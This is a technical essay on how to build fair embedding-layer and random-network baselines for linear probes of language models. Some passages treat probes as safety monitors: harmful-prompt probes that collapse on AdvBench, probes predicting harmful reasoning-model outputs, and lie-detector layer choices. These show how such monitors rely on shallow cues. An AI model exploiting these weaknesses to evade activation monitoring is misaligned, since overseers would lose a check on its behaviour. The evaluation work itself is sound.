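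The determiner is the most informative case because a word such as "the" occurs in all four patterns. A probe on its vector cannot score above 90% unless attention has brought in information from other words, so the result rules out the possibility that the probe uses only the token at its own position. Liu and Wu go further and conclude that BERT encodes the patterns as abstractions.

Liu and Wu's search patterns suggest a simpler explanation. They found way sentences by searching for a verb, a possessive and the word "way", so the word "way" alone is enough to identify a quarter of the dataset. One of their two searches for caused-motion sentences required a preposition, and one of those for ditransitives required a pronoun after the verb. A classifier could separate many of the sentences based only on which of these words are present. Liu and Wu give no score for averaged embeddings, so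 it is unclear how much of the 90% this would explain. The similar scores across positions are also consistent with attention merely gathering words, since heads with broad attention would give every token much the same summary of the sentence. However, each position could also gather the words and then perform some computation to combine them.

The starting score is surprisingly low. Verbs such as "give" favour the ditransitive, so a probe on the verb should score above 25% using the verb's embedding alone, and that information normally persists in the residual stream. A problem with the probes at layer 1 could therefore explain part of the jump.

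Liu and Wu also measured how much attention each word receives. Attention to the object differed most between the patterns, followed by attention to the verb, and they conclude that BERT's attention specialises in the relation between the two. But the object in a "way" sentence is always the noun "way", so attention to it could differ from attention to other objects even in a model that does not represent sentence patterns.

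### What a rise above averaged embeddings shows

A probe on averaged embeddings draws on every word, so it is a much stricter baseline than a probe on the last token's embedding. It can use only additive cues, where each word raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount whatever the other words are. If a middle-layer probe clearly beats it, the blocks have probably contributed more than a count of words.

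Some datasets contain no additive cues. One example is the set of four statements "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan", "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France". To classify them all correctly, an additive probe would have to score both true statements above its threshold and both false ones below it. This is impossible because the two true statements together contain the same words as the two false ones, so both pairs have the same total score whatever scores the probe gives the words.

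The same reasoning applies to any dataset of equally long statements in which each city and each country appears equally often in true and false statements. The averaged embeddings then have the same mean in both classes. When the probe's weights are zero, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the difference between those means, so it is zero. The loss is convex, so zero weights are optimal, and the probe gives every statement the same probability.

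Each word's balance between true and false statements has to hold in the training data. If a random split puts "Paris is in France" in the test set, "Paris" and "France" will occur more often in false statements than in true ones among the remaining examples. The probe learns to associate these words with falsehood and can score below chance on the test set.

A probe can score high on a balanced dataset only if the effect of "France" depends on whether "Paris" is also present. A linear probe cannot create this interaction from a sum of embeddings, so the blocks must have produced it. But the interaction need not represent truth, because the model might represent only how often two names occur together in its training text. Word order can also carry information that averaging the embeddings loses.

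*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this idea to set a threshold. It trains mean-pooled probes to distinguish between paired texts that differ in moral content. On its "compositional" pairs, a probe must beat a classifier based on TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rare words, by at least 10 percentage points. This rules out most explanations based on the presence of particular words. But TF-IDF treats "kind" and "generous" as unrelated, while their embeddings may be similar. A probe on averaged embeddings might therefore meet the threshold without using any of the blocks' computation.

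A sentence's parse tree, which describes how its words group into phrases, is another property that isolated words barely reveal. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, trained small BERT-style models on sentences generated by a probabilistic grammar, so meaning offered no clue to structure. They used probes to reconstruct the trees and scored the reconstructions by F1. Probes on layer 0 scored below 41%, about the same as a rule that assumes every sentence branches to the right. A linear probe on the best layer of a 12-layer model reached 71.3%.

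Zhao and colleagues call the gap between a layer and layer 0 "sensitivity", and treat a large gap as confirmation that the layer contains the information. Here too, layer 0 gives the probe little more than one word at a time. A model with a single layer already reached 63.2%, so one round of attention accounts for most of the gap. Much of that could come from copying the neighbouring words, which reveal a good deal about where a phrase begins or ends. Tenney and colleagues had tested for this with a baseline that placed a small convolution over the layer 0 vectors, which gave the probe each word together with its immediate neighbours. Only an improvement beyond that baseline points to longer-range context.

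### Untrained networks as a separate control

Averaged embeddings show how well a probe can do from the words alone, without any blocks. Another control keeps the blocks but removes what they learned, by training the same probe on the activations of a network with the same design and random weights. Networks usually start from small random weights, which make the dot products between queries and keys small and attention nearly even. An untrained block therefore behaves much like the head in the worked example, and a final-token probe can improve with depth although the network has learned nothing.

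*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that in 2017 Conneau and colleagues reached up to 80.7% accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, with linear probes on untrained recurrent networks. Tenney and colleagues compared against an ELMo with random weights above layer 0, and Clark and colleagues did the same with BERT. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues from the strong scores of random networks that accuracy alone is not a good guide to what a representation encodes. It proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the representation, and reports large differences between trained and random networks on that measure.

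*Probing via Prompting* (2022) compares GPT-2 with a randomly reset copy and holds that an ideal probe should score low on the copy. This is reasonable if the task depends on something the model must learn. But if single words predict the label, any competent probe will score well on the copy, because random blocks still preserve information about which words are present, and the high score is then a fault of the dataset rather than the probe.

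*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. In its first experiment, linear probes predict the sentiment of film reviews from mean-pooled BERT activations, using 1,000 sentences. The experiment then repeats the procedure on 100 copies of BERT, each with its own random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT do much better than guessing, but no layer is statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers do trend upwards. When the probes predict part of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

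The paper's third experiment repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's test with place names on a small model, Pythia 160M. The random copies keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the blocks. When the probe averages over the tokens of each name, it reaches an R² of about 0.45 at layer 0, so the embeddings alone contain a good deal of geographic information. Passing them through random blocks lowers R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks do slightly better than the random ones. Mixing could not help because averaging had already given the probe every token. The embeddings can therefore be a stricter baseline than a random network when the probe averages over tokens, but a random network is more informative when the probe reads only the final token, because mixing alone can then raise accuracy.

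Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained small language models on synthetic stories and probed them for each story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature, using a weighted pool of all the story's tokens. In the larger models, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to detect these features internally, and they used a random network to check that argument.

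To test this, Finke and colleagues repeated the probing on two altered versions of their 35-million-parameter model. With attention ablated, the probes kept 50% to 80% of their accuracy. With every weight re-initialised, they kept about 40%, still above chance. Finke and colleagues conclude that the trained model learns useful representations, and the drop in accuracy supports this. But if ablation stopped all exchange between tokens, at least half of the accuracy was available from words processed one at a time. The true share may be higher, since the rest of the model had learned to work with attention in place.

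A probe that scores high on an untrained network may still be using more than the words themselves. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) froze the blocks of random transformers and trained only the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. These networks solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly, including modular addition, so random blocks can combine inputs usefully when the embeddings suit them. In a probing control, nobody tunes the embeddings to the task, so the random blocks are less likely to combine words usefully, but they still could.

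The gap between a trained and an untrained network does not measure computation either, because training also improves aggregation. A trained attention head can put most of its weight on the adjectives in a film review and almost none on words like "the". A probe on its output could then be far more accurate than a probe on an untrained network, even though the head only passed on individual words.

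## How is a fair embedding-layer baseline built?

An embedding-layer baseline is fair if the probe at layer 0 has as good a chance of predicting the label as the probe at the deeper layer it is compared with. Identical settings do not guarantee this, because the choice of tokens, the strength of regularisation and the way researchers pick the best layer can all lower the score at layer 0 or inflate the scores at deeper layers.

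### Which tokens the probe reads

In the middle of a network, final-token and mean-pooled probes can perform almost equally well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared them on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative Yelp reviews, using a layer a little under halfway up in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The final-token probes had AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983. Mean pooling lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truth and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment.

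They also tried max pooling, which scores every token and keeps the highest score. Performance fell by between 0.04 and 0.10, but they had reused the probe direction computed at the last token. They point out that the drop shows only that this direction does not carry over to other tokens. A baseline that pools the embeddings therefore needs a probe trained on pooled embeddings.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found a much larger difference. They used a reasoning model's activations on the prompt and the written-out reasoning to predict whether its final response would be harmful. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 72.0% for the last token and 91.3% for mean pooling. The last-token probe's output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a single reading from a long text was unreliable.

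Neither comparison covers the embedding layer, where the choice of tokens can matter most. That choice changes a middle-layer score by less than two points in Sadeghi and Becker's data, but it moved the layer 0 score from about 50% to 87% in the ambition dataset of Abdelwahab and colleagues. A paper that plots a final-token curve should therefore also show a pooled score at layer 0, and ideally one at the middle layer, to separate the effects of depth and pooling.

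For properties of single words, researchers also have to choose what text, if any, surrounds the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone. They presented each word alone, in a fixed question, or in 50 sampled sentences, averaging the vectors from the sentences. Context raised the scores and gave flatter curves with earlier peaks than words presented alone. Apart from effects of position and tokenisation, context cannot alter a word's layer 0 vector, so the choice of context can change the apparent rise from layer 0 without changing the baseline.

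### Scale and regularisation

Most probes include a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}(w \cdot h_i + b,\; y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

If one layer's activations are $s$ times smaller than another's, the probe needs weights $s$ times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty on those weights is $s^2$ times larger. A value of $\lambda$ that is harmless in a middle layer can therefore make the probe underfit at layer 0.

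Activations tend to grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that their length increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. If the spread between examples grows in proportion, a factor of 4.4 makes a fixed penalty about 19 times stronger at the shallow end. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the growth for a simple case in which each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum is then $L$, so the length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that growth is faster when the updates point the same way as the existing vector.

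Pooling makes the problem worse at layer 0. The average of $n$ unrelated token embeddings has $1/n$ of the variance of one embedding. For a text of 25 tokens, the standard deviation falls to a fifth and a fixed penalty acts 25 times as strongly. In deeper layers, vectors at different positions share information about the text, so averaging reduces their variance less.

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data alone. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this, but divides by one if a feature never varies. This matters at layer 0 because when every text ends in the same full stop, all the features of a final-token probe are constant, and dividing by their standard deviation would mean dividing by zero or magnifying rounding errors. Sadeghi and Becker instead express the penalty as a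 multiple of the average variance within each class. That variance was about 0.01 per dimension in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the same raw penalty would have had very different effects in the two models.

Layers can need different regularisation penalties even after standardisation, so each probe needs its own tuning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tries five values from 0.01 to 100 for every probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) uses the same probing procedure and data split for its token-embedding baseline as for the deeper layer.

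The range of penalties also has to be wide enough. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether the code it was about to write would pass its tests. Tuning most often selected the strongest of the five penalties, so an even stronger one might have done better. If a stronger penalty would do better at layer 0 and nobody extends the range, the baseline is too low.

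### Numerical precision and the choice of metric

A pooled baseline can also fail because of low numerical precision. In the submitted version of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' paper, mean-pooled probes scored near chance because of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. The probe computed one score per class, and these scores shared a large term, roughly 1,000 to 10,000, but differed from each other by only about 1. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, so scores of 2,003.2 and 2,001.9 both become 2,000 and the difference between the classes disappears. Rerunning the evaluation in 32-bit precision produced the 91.3% average.

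An error like this at the embedding layer would be easy to miss, because researchers who want to show that a property can't be predicted from the words alone hope for a pooled score near chance. A simple check is to run the same code on a label that depends on one common word, such as whether a short text contains "not". A pooled probe at layer 0 should get almost every example right.

The choice of metric can also hide a signal. In a layer-by-layer test by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, one pooled probe at layer 0 had a balanced accuracy of 49.9% and an F1 score of zero, yet its AUROC was 0.64. The probe ranked harmful examples above harmless ones more often than chance, but its threshold was in the wrong place. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. The layers are numbered 0 to 31, so layer 0 is probably the output of the first block, but the same problem can occur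 at the embedding layer.

### Which examples go into training and test sets

Every layer should use the same training and test examples, so that differences in accuracy between layers don't come from the choice of split. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) uses the same sample and folds at every layer and for a control with shuffled labels. Wherever the task allows, it also keeps all of a speaker's recordings in either the training or the test set, so that a probe cannot score well by recognising voices.

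The equivalent risk with text is that the layer 0 probe memorises a label for each word, as it must in a control task. If the label depends only on the word and the test set repeats words from the training set, the baseline will be too high. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They avoided this problem because no word they asked about appeared in both training and test data. Even so, layer 0 supplied 73% of the last-letter signal at the word's own tokens that the word's length and set of letters could not predict.

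Some of that 73% may still come from memorisation. Acharya and colleagues held out words but not tokens, and many words share an ending. If the tokenizer splits both "unboxing" and "regifting" so that the last token is "ing", a probe trained on one can predict the last letter of the other without learning anything general about spelling. They note that splitting by token would settle the question.

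When the examples are whole texts, those that share most of their material should stay on the same side of the split. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, and Sadeghi and Becker put all the answers to a question on the same side. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps its matched pairs together during cross-validation. Separating matched examples can also make the baseline too low, as with the balanced statements about cities and countries. If a dataset comes from a few sentence templates, holding out whole templates tests whether the probe has learned each template's wording.

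These precautions stop a probe from memorising particular items, but they do not remove a lexical shortcut present in every template and entity. The stricter split must also apply to all layers, because testing layer 0 on new words and the middle layers on familiar ones would by itself produce a rise in accuracy between them.

### The best of many layers against a single try

Papers often compare layer 0 with the peak of the curve. The peak is the highest of many scores, so it is more likely than layer 0's single score to be high by chance.

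Suppose a model has 33 layers, counting the embeddings, and none of them contains any information about a balanced yes-or-no label. With 200 test items, each probe's accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 33 independent scores is expected to be about 2.1 standard errors above the average of 50%, or about 57%. Layer 0 has an expected score of 50%, so the curve appears to show a gain of about seven points. If layer 0 is one of the candidates for the peak, the apparent gain can never be negative.

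Neighbouring layers in a real model are correlated. They have similar activations and their probes are tested on the same items, so chance tends to raise their accuracies together. The table gives the expected peak for 33 independent layers and for layers so strongly correlated that they behave like five independent ones.

| Test items | Standard error | Expected peak, 33 independent layers | Expected peak, equivalent of 5 layers |
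|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 57.4% | 54.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 50.8% |

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this bias in models trained on recordings of brain activity. They chose a layer $\hat{s}$ on validation data and compared its test score with the best test score at any layer:

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}}$$

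Here $M_s$ is the probe's score at layer $s$, and $\pi$ is the amount that choosing the peak layer on the test set adds to the score. $\pi$ averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 cases, it reversed the comparison between the peak and the model's output layer. The bias can be much smaller. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers per model and found averages between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.

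The remedy is to choose the layer on data that plays no part in the final score. Di Cicco did this with nested cross-validation on 444 programming tasks:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks as a test set.
2. Divide the rest into five parts and use cross-validation to score every combination of layer and penalty.
3. Retrain the best combination on the whole 80% and score it once on the test set.
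4. Repeat with 50 different random splits and average the results.

The average AUROC was 0.881. Di Cicco covered only layers 29 to 36, so the paper has no embedding-layer baseline. To add one, a researcher would follow the same steps but fix the layer at 0 and tune only the penalty.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes a simpler approach, choosing the layer by cross-validation on the training data and leaving the evaluation sets untouched. Another simple option is to fix the layer in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did at about 44% of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, the fixed layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best in every model.

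Separate data helps only if it resembles the data that the claim is about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a general validation procedure to choose layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, which then performed weakly or near chance on most of the evaluations. The main results use later layers for those probes, chosen with role-play data.

### Seeds and confidence intervals

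Scores also vary with the random seed, which determines things like which examples are sampled. When Acharya and colleagues repeated preliminary runs with three seeds on five models, the standard deviation of individual scores reached 0.042, more than twice their largest selection bias. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) averages seven seeds to choose each layer. On a separate test split with three new seeds, the chosen layer's score was still lower in 9 of 12 models.

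An interval over repeated splits can be too narrow. Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 splits, but all of them reuse the same 444 tasks, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would change with 444 new tasks. It shows only how precisely the 50 splits determine their own average. A standard approximation for AUROC, applied to the 178 tasks the model solved and the 266 it failed, gives about ± 0.035. Treating grouped answers as independent can also make an interval too narrow, since seven answers to one question carry less information than answers to seven questions.

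When comparing two layers, the most useful confidence interval is the one for the difference between their scores. A paired bootstrap estimates it by resampling the test items many times and recomputing both scores on each resample, so the effect of items that are hard for both probes cancels out. Sadeghi and Becker used this method to compare two probe directions at one layer. The scores differed by 0.0065, and the standard error of the difference was 0.0023, so the gap was clear. The 95% interval for the better score alone was about ± 0.008, wide enough to include the other score.

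### What a paper should report

A reader can judge an embedding-layer baseline if the paper gives:

- whether layer 0 is the embedding output or the output of the first block
- the layer 0 score for both final-token and mean-pooled reading, with a separately trained probe for each
- how the activations were scaled, and the range of penalties tried at each layer
- the numerical precision, and the result of a check on a label that one word determines
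- what the split holds out (words, tokens, entities, questions or templates), with the same split at every layer
- which data determined the choice of layer, and how many layers were candidates
- the number of test items and seeds, and a confidence interval for the difference between layer 0 and the chosen layer

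## What does high accuracy at the embedding layer or first blocks mean?

Even with a carefully built baseline, a probe at layer 0 sometimes scores almost as well as one in the middle of the network. That result alone does not show that the middle-layer probe only recognises words, because high accuracy at layer 0 has several possible explanations with different consequences.

| Explanation | Example | How to recognise it |
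|---|---|---|
| Lexical shortcut | "Allegedly" occurs only in the false statements | The layer 0 score falls on texts from another source |
| Property carried by words | "The" is a determiner wherever it occurs | The layer 0 score holds up on texts from another source |
| Knowledge stored in the embedding | The vector for "Lyon" resembles those of other French cities | The layer 0 probe succeeds on words missing from its training data |
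| Leak through the final token | One class ends in question marks, the other in full stops | A table of the usual label for each final token does as well as the probe |

The explanations can overlap. A probe may identify nouns partly because it has memorised common ones and partly because the embeddings of nouns resemble one another. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data separates the two effects.

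A leak through the final token is the easiest to confirm, because appending the same token to every text brings a final-token probe at layer 0 down to chance. The original final token is still in the text, so probes at later layers can still pick up the leak.

### Properties that words carry

Part of speech is the standard example of a property that can largely be predicted from the word alone. Probes on the embedding layer reached about 90% accuracy in work from 2018, and the figure is similar for Llama 3 8B, a current model. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) predicted 17 part-of-speech tags from its activations on a corpus of English from many genres. A probe on layer 0 had an accuracy of 88% and a macro F1 of 0.78 (the average of the F1 scores for each tag, which counts rare and common tags equally). At layer 30, near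 the output, accuracy was 92% and macro F1 was 0.84. Context therefore removes about a third of the errors, presumably for words like "drink" that can be a noun or a verb.

They mainly studied a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each activation as a small set of active features chosen from about 131,000. Probes on these features scored 88% and 0.78 at layer 30, the same as probes on the plain embeddings. Scores for individual tags barely changed across the model's layers, dipping slightly in the last few. We would expect this for part of speech if most of the information needed to predict the tag comes from the word itself and the residual stream preserves that information.

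Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control task with random tags, following Hewitt and Liang. Accuracy fell to 54% and macro F1 to 0.42, and they conclude that lexical identity "plays a minor role". The layer 0 result suggests the opposite, because that probe receives only the embedding of the word's first token and still scores 88%.

The two results are compatible if "lexical identity" covers both memorising an arbitrary label for each word and using what a word's embedding has in common with the embeddings of similar words. The control measures memorisation. Similarity between embeddings helps the probe predict real tags but not random ones. The control therefore shows that memorisation does not explain the whole score, but it does not show that the probe needs context.

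Toxicity is a harder case because whether words carry it depends on what "toxic" means. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity probe on last-token activations at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They then replaced the model's feed-forward parts with transcoders, which approximate each part's output as a sum of a few active features, so that they could trace how much each feature contributes to the probe's score. For each layer, they tried to predict the score on 100 prompts from a list of which features were present.

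Two features from the first block provided most of the predictive information. One activates on insults about a person's mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half the prompts and shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10.

Palit and colleagues number this block 0, but they take its features from the input to the first feed-forward layer, after one round of attention, so the features are not embeddings. A feature that fires on a swear word could still depend almost entirely on that word, since the word's embedding remains in the residual stream at that position.

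The training data help explain the result. They come from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites. Palit and colleagues argue that the pairing keeps the topic constant, so the probe has to detect the intent to harm. The pairing does control for topic, but polite rewrites remove the offensive words, so the difference between the classes is concentrated in those words. The early features respond to toxicity itself if "toxic" means offensively worded, but they would be a lexical shortcut for a monitor meant to detect hostile intent.

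Calling the second feature an expletive detector may also be too narrow. It was present in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that in these prompts it reflects the style of film reviews. Examples of a feature's strongest activations can therefore show only part of what a probe uses.

### Knowledge stored in the embeddings

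A word's embedding can contain facts about what the word refers to. Places in the same region tend to appear in texts alongside the same languages, institutions and kinds of weather, so training on text can give their names similar embeddings. A probe may then estimate the location of a city it was not trained on, even though no block has processed the name.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on static word embeddings such as GloVe, which come from word co-occurrence statistics and predate transformers. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and tested on about 7,000 held-out places and as many historical figures. Depending on the embeddings, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. Probes on Llama 2 reached about 0.9 for places, so the transformer adds a good deal,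 but static embeddings alone reach more than half of that score.

As Barenholtz points out, Gurnee and Tegmark's curves start at layer 1, so they could not have shown this. Even a layer 0 score from the last token would have been misleading. The Pythia tokenizer splits 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three, so the last token is usually only a fragment of the name. Knowledge stored in the embeddings may therefore produce high accuracy at layer 0 for a mean-pooled probe but low accuracy for a final-token probe.

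Part of the transformer's advantage comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tested static vectors that represent Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that two towns with the same name get different vectors. These vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama 2 7B on year of death. The match shows that a curve can rise because the blocks identify the place, after which fixed associations with that place would be enough to predict its coordinates. It doesn't prove that the transformers store geography as the static vectors do.

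Barenholtz's test on emotions helps separate stored knowledge from a lexical shortcut. A language model wrote stories about characters feeling one of twelve emotions and was told never to name the emotion. Directions computed from the static embeddings of these stories identified the emotion with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Barenholtz then computed a second set of directions without using any stories, by taking the vector for each emotion's name and subtracting the average vector of the other eleven names. These directions alone captured a substantial share of the signal. They cannot have been fitted to quirks of the stories, so their success comes from associations already in the embeddings.

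### A graded case: ten emotions

Many results fall between a property that individual words determine and one that requires context. *From Encoding to Generation* probes Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions, including fear, anger, loneliness and gratitude. The probes use mean-pooled activations from 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each emotion, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger. The paper selects layer 11 by cross-validation on the training texts and reports accuracy on the remaining 800 texts. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

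| Method | Accuracy | Texts correct out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% | 80 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 85 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% | 436 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6% | 437 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% | 509 |

The layer 11 probe scores 53.6 points above chance. The embedding-layer probe, which uses representations from before any block has run, scores 44.5 points above chance, or 83% of that margin.

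The scores of the two word-based baselines differ by a single text, although only the embeddings can reflect that two words are similar in meaning. If that information helped much, the embedding-layer probe should score higher. The simplest explanation for the near-tie is that both methods depend on which words occur and that similarity between words adds little here.

The tie doesn't prove this. Averaging compresses a whole text into 3,072 numbers, which could lower the embedding-layer probe's accuracy as much as word similarity raises it. The two methods might also succeed on different texts, and the paper does not report how often they agree.

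That leaves 9.1 points, or 73 more correctly classified texts, to attribute to the model's computation. If the two probes' errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gain may come from combining words. "Passing of my mother", one of the descriptions labelled devastated, contains no word for an emotion, and "passing" on its own could also refer to an exam.

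The gain may also come partly from information about individual words being easier for the probe to use at layer 11. With only 80 training examples per emotion, the layer 11 probe still reached 58.7%, more than either baseline reached with 320. With far more training data, the baselines might narrow the gap a little. But layer 11 may also have lost some information that the embeddings contain, in which case subtracting a baseline score from the layer 11 score understates what the blocks add, a problem that conditional probing addresses.

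The gain from using hidden states instead of TF-IDF depends on which emotions are compared. Hidden states gave 98.0% accuracy in telling furious from grateful, while TF-IDF gave 87.5%. For afraid and terrified, hidden states gave 60.3% and TF-IDF 61.4%, so the model's processing brought no benefit. People may use those two labels for the same situations.

The choice of measure also affects how high the curve appears to start. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe can already classify more than half the texts by emotion from the embeddings. The paper also computes Fisher's ratio, which compares the spread between emotions with the spread within each one, and this triples from 0.028 at the embeddings to 0.086 at layer 13. A plot of the ratio alone would suggest that the emotions take shape in the middle of the network.

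Neither baseline shows whether the useful words are shortcuts. "Thankful" indicates gratitude in almost any text, but "casino", which appears in one of the descriptions labelled hopeful, might indicate hope only in this dataset. Testing the embedding-layer probe on descriptions from another source would show how much of its 54.5% accuracy depends on such shortcuts.

### A flat curve near the ceiling

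If the words or format of a dataset separate the classes almost perfectly, the whole accuracy curve is high and nearly flat. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this in *False Sense of Security* with probes for harmful prompts. They trained the probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval, then tested them on held-out prompts from the same two datasets and on AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests.

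| Model | Layer | Same datasets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

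"First layer" here most likely means the output of the first block. Wang and colleagues call it the "first layer (after embedding)", which could also describe the embedding output. However, they number layers from 1 and define each layer's activation as the previous layer's activation plus the current layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, so the embeddings are layer 0.

If so, the 94.2% score may reflect words from anywhere in the prompt, although the probes read only the last token. The model has still done very little processing by that point.

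Every prompt in AdvBench is harmful, so an accuracy of 24.0% means that the probe classified about three quarters of them as harmless, which is worse than random guessing. The cues that the probes learned at all three depths evidently favor the wrong label on this dataset. Wang and colleagues treat the similar pattern across layers as further evidence that the probes rely on superficial features.

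Their evidence supports that view for the probes as a group, but near-perfect accuracy hides differences between layers because it leaves the curve little room to rise. In Gemma, the error rate on the original datasets fell from 5.8% at the first layer to 0.3% at the middle one, a factor of 19. On AdvBench, accuracy was 8 to 14 points higher at the middle layer than at the first in all three models. The deeper probes may therefore use more than the early cue, although not enough to classify most of the new prompts correctly.

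A model can represent the property even when the curve is flat. When Wang and colleagues asked the same Gemma model directly whether prompts were safe, it classified 99.2% of AdvBench correctly. The model can make the distinction, but the probe's training data contained an easier way to separate the two classes, so the probe could fit the data without using that distinction.

### Does the middle-layer probe use the same cue?

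High accuracy at the embedding layer or first blocks shows that the words or their format contained a usable cue. A probe at a later layer, such as layer 15, may not rely on that cue, because each probe learns whatever separates the classes most easily at its own layer, and this may change between layers while accuracy stays the same.

The total emotion scores don't tell us how many texts both probes classified correctly. The embedding-layer probe got 436 of the 800 texts right and the layer 11 probe got 509, so the overlap could be anywhere from 145 to 436. If it is 436, the layer 11 probe got every text that the embedding-layer probe could classify from the words alone, plus 73 more. If it is lower, the layer 11 probe missed some of those easier texts but got more than 73 harder ones.

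The original cue may well survive into the middle of the network. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to recover the input token from the activation at its position. This is easy in the earliest layers, but accuracy does not decline steadily with depth, and the paper warns against assuming a smooth progression from words to meaning. Palit and colleagues similarly note of their own curves that high accuracy at a deep layer may only reflect information that the residual stream has retained since much earlier.

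Palit and colleagues' toxicity results suggest that the deeper probes use the early cue, since the same two first-block features help predict the probe's score throughout the network. The evidence is mainly correlational. When they removed about 190 features at once, the toxicity score at layer 22 fell from 102.5 to 41.3. Removing only the two early features would show how much of the score depends on them.

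Scoring both probes on texts where the cue and the property disagree would show whether the middle-layer probe relies only on the cue that the layer 0 probe uses. For toxicity, "That was a damn good goal" contains an expletive but no hostility, and "Nobody here would miss you" is hostile but contains no offensive word. If the middle-layer probe makes the same mistakes as the layer 0 probe on many such texts, it is probably using the same cue. If it classifies them correctly while the layer 0 probe gets them wrong, it must be using something else as well. The comparison has to be text by text, because two probes can have the same accuracy and fail on different examples.

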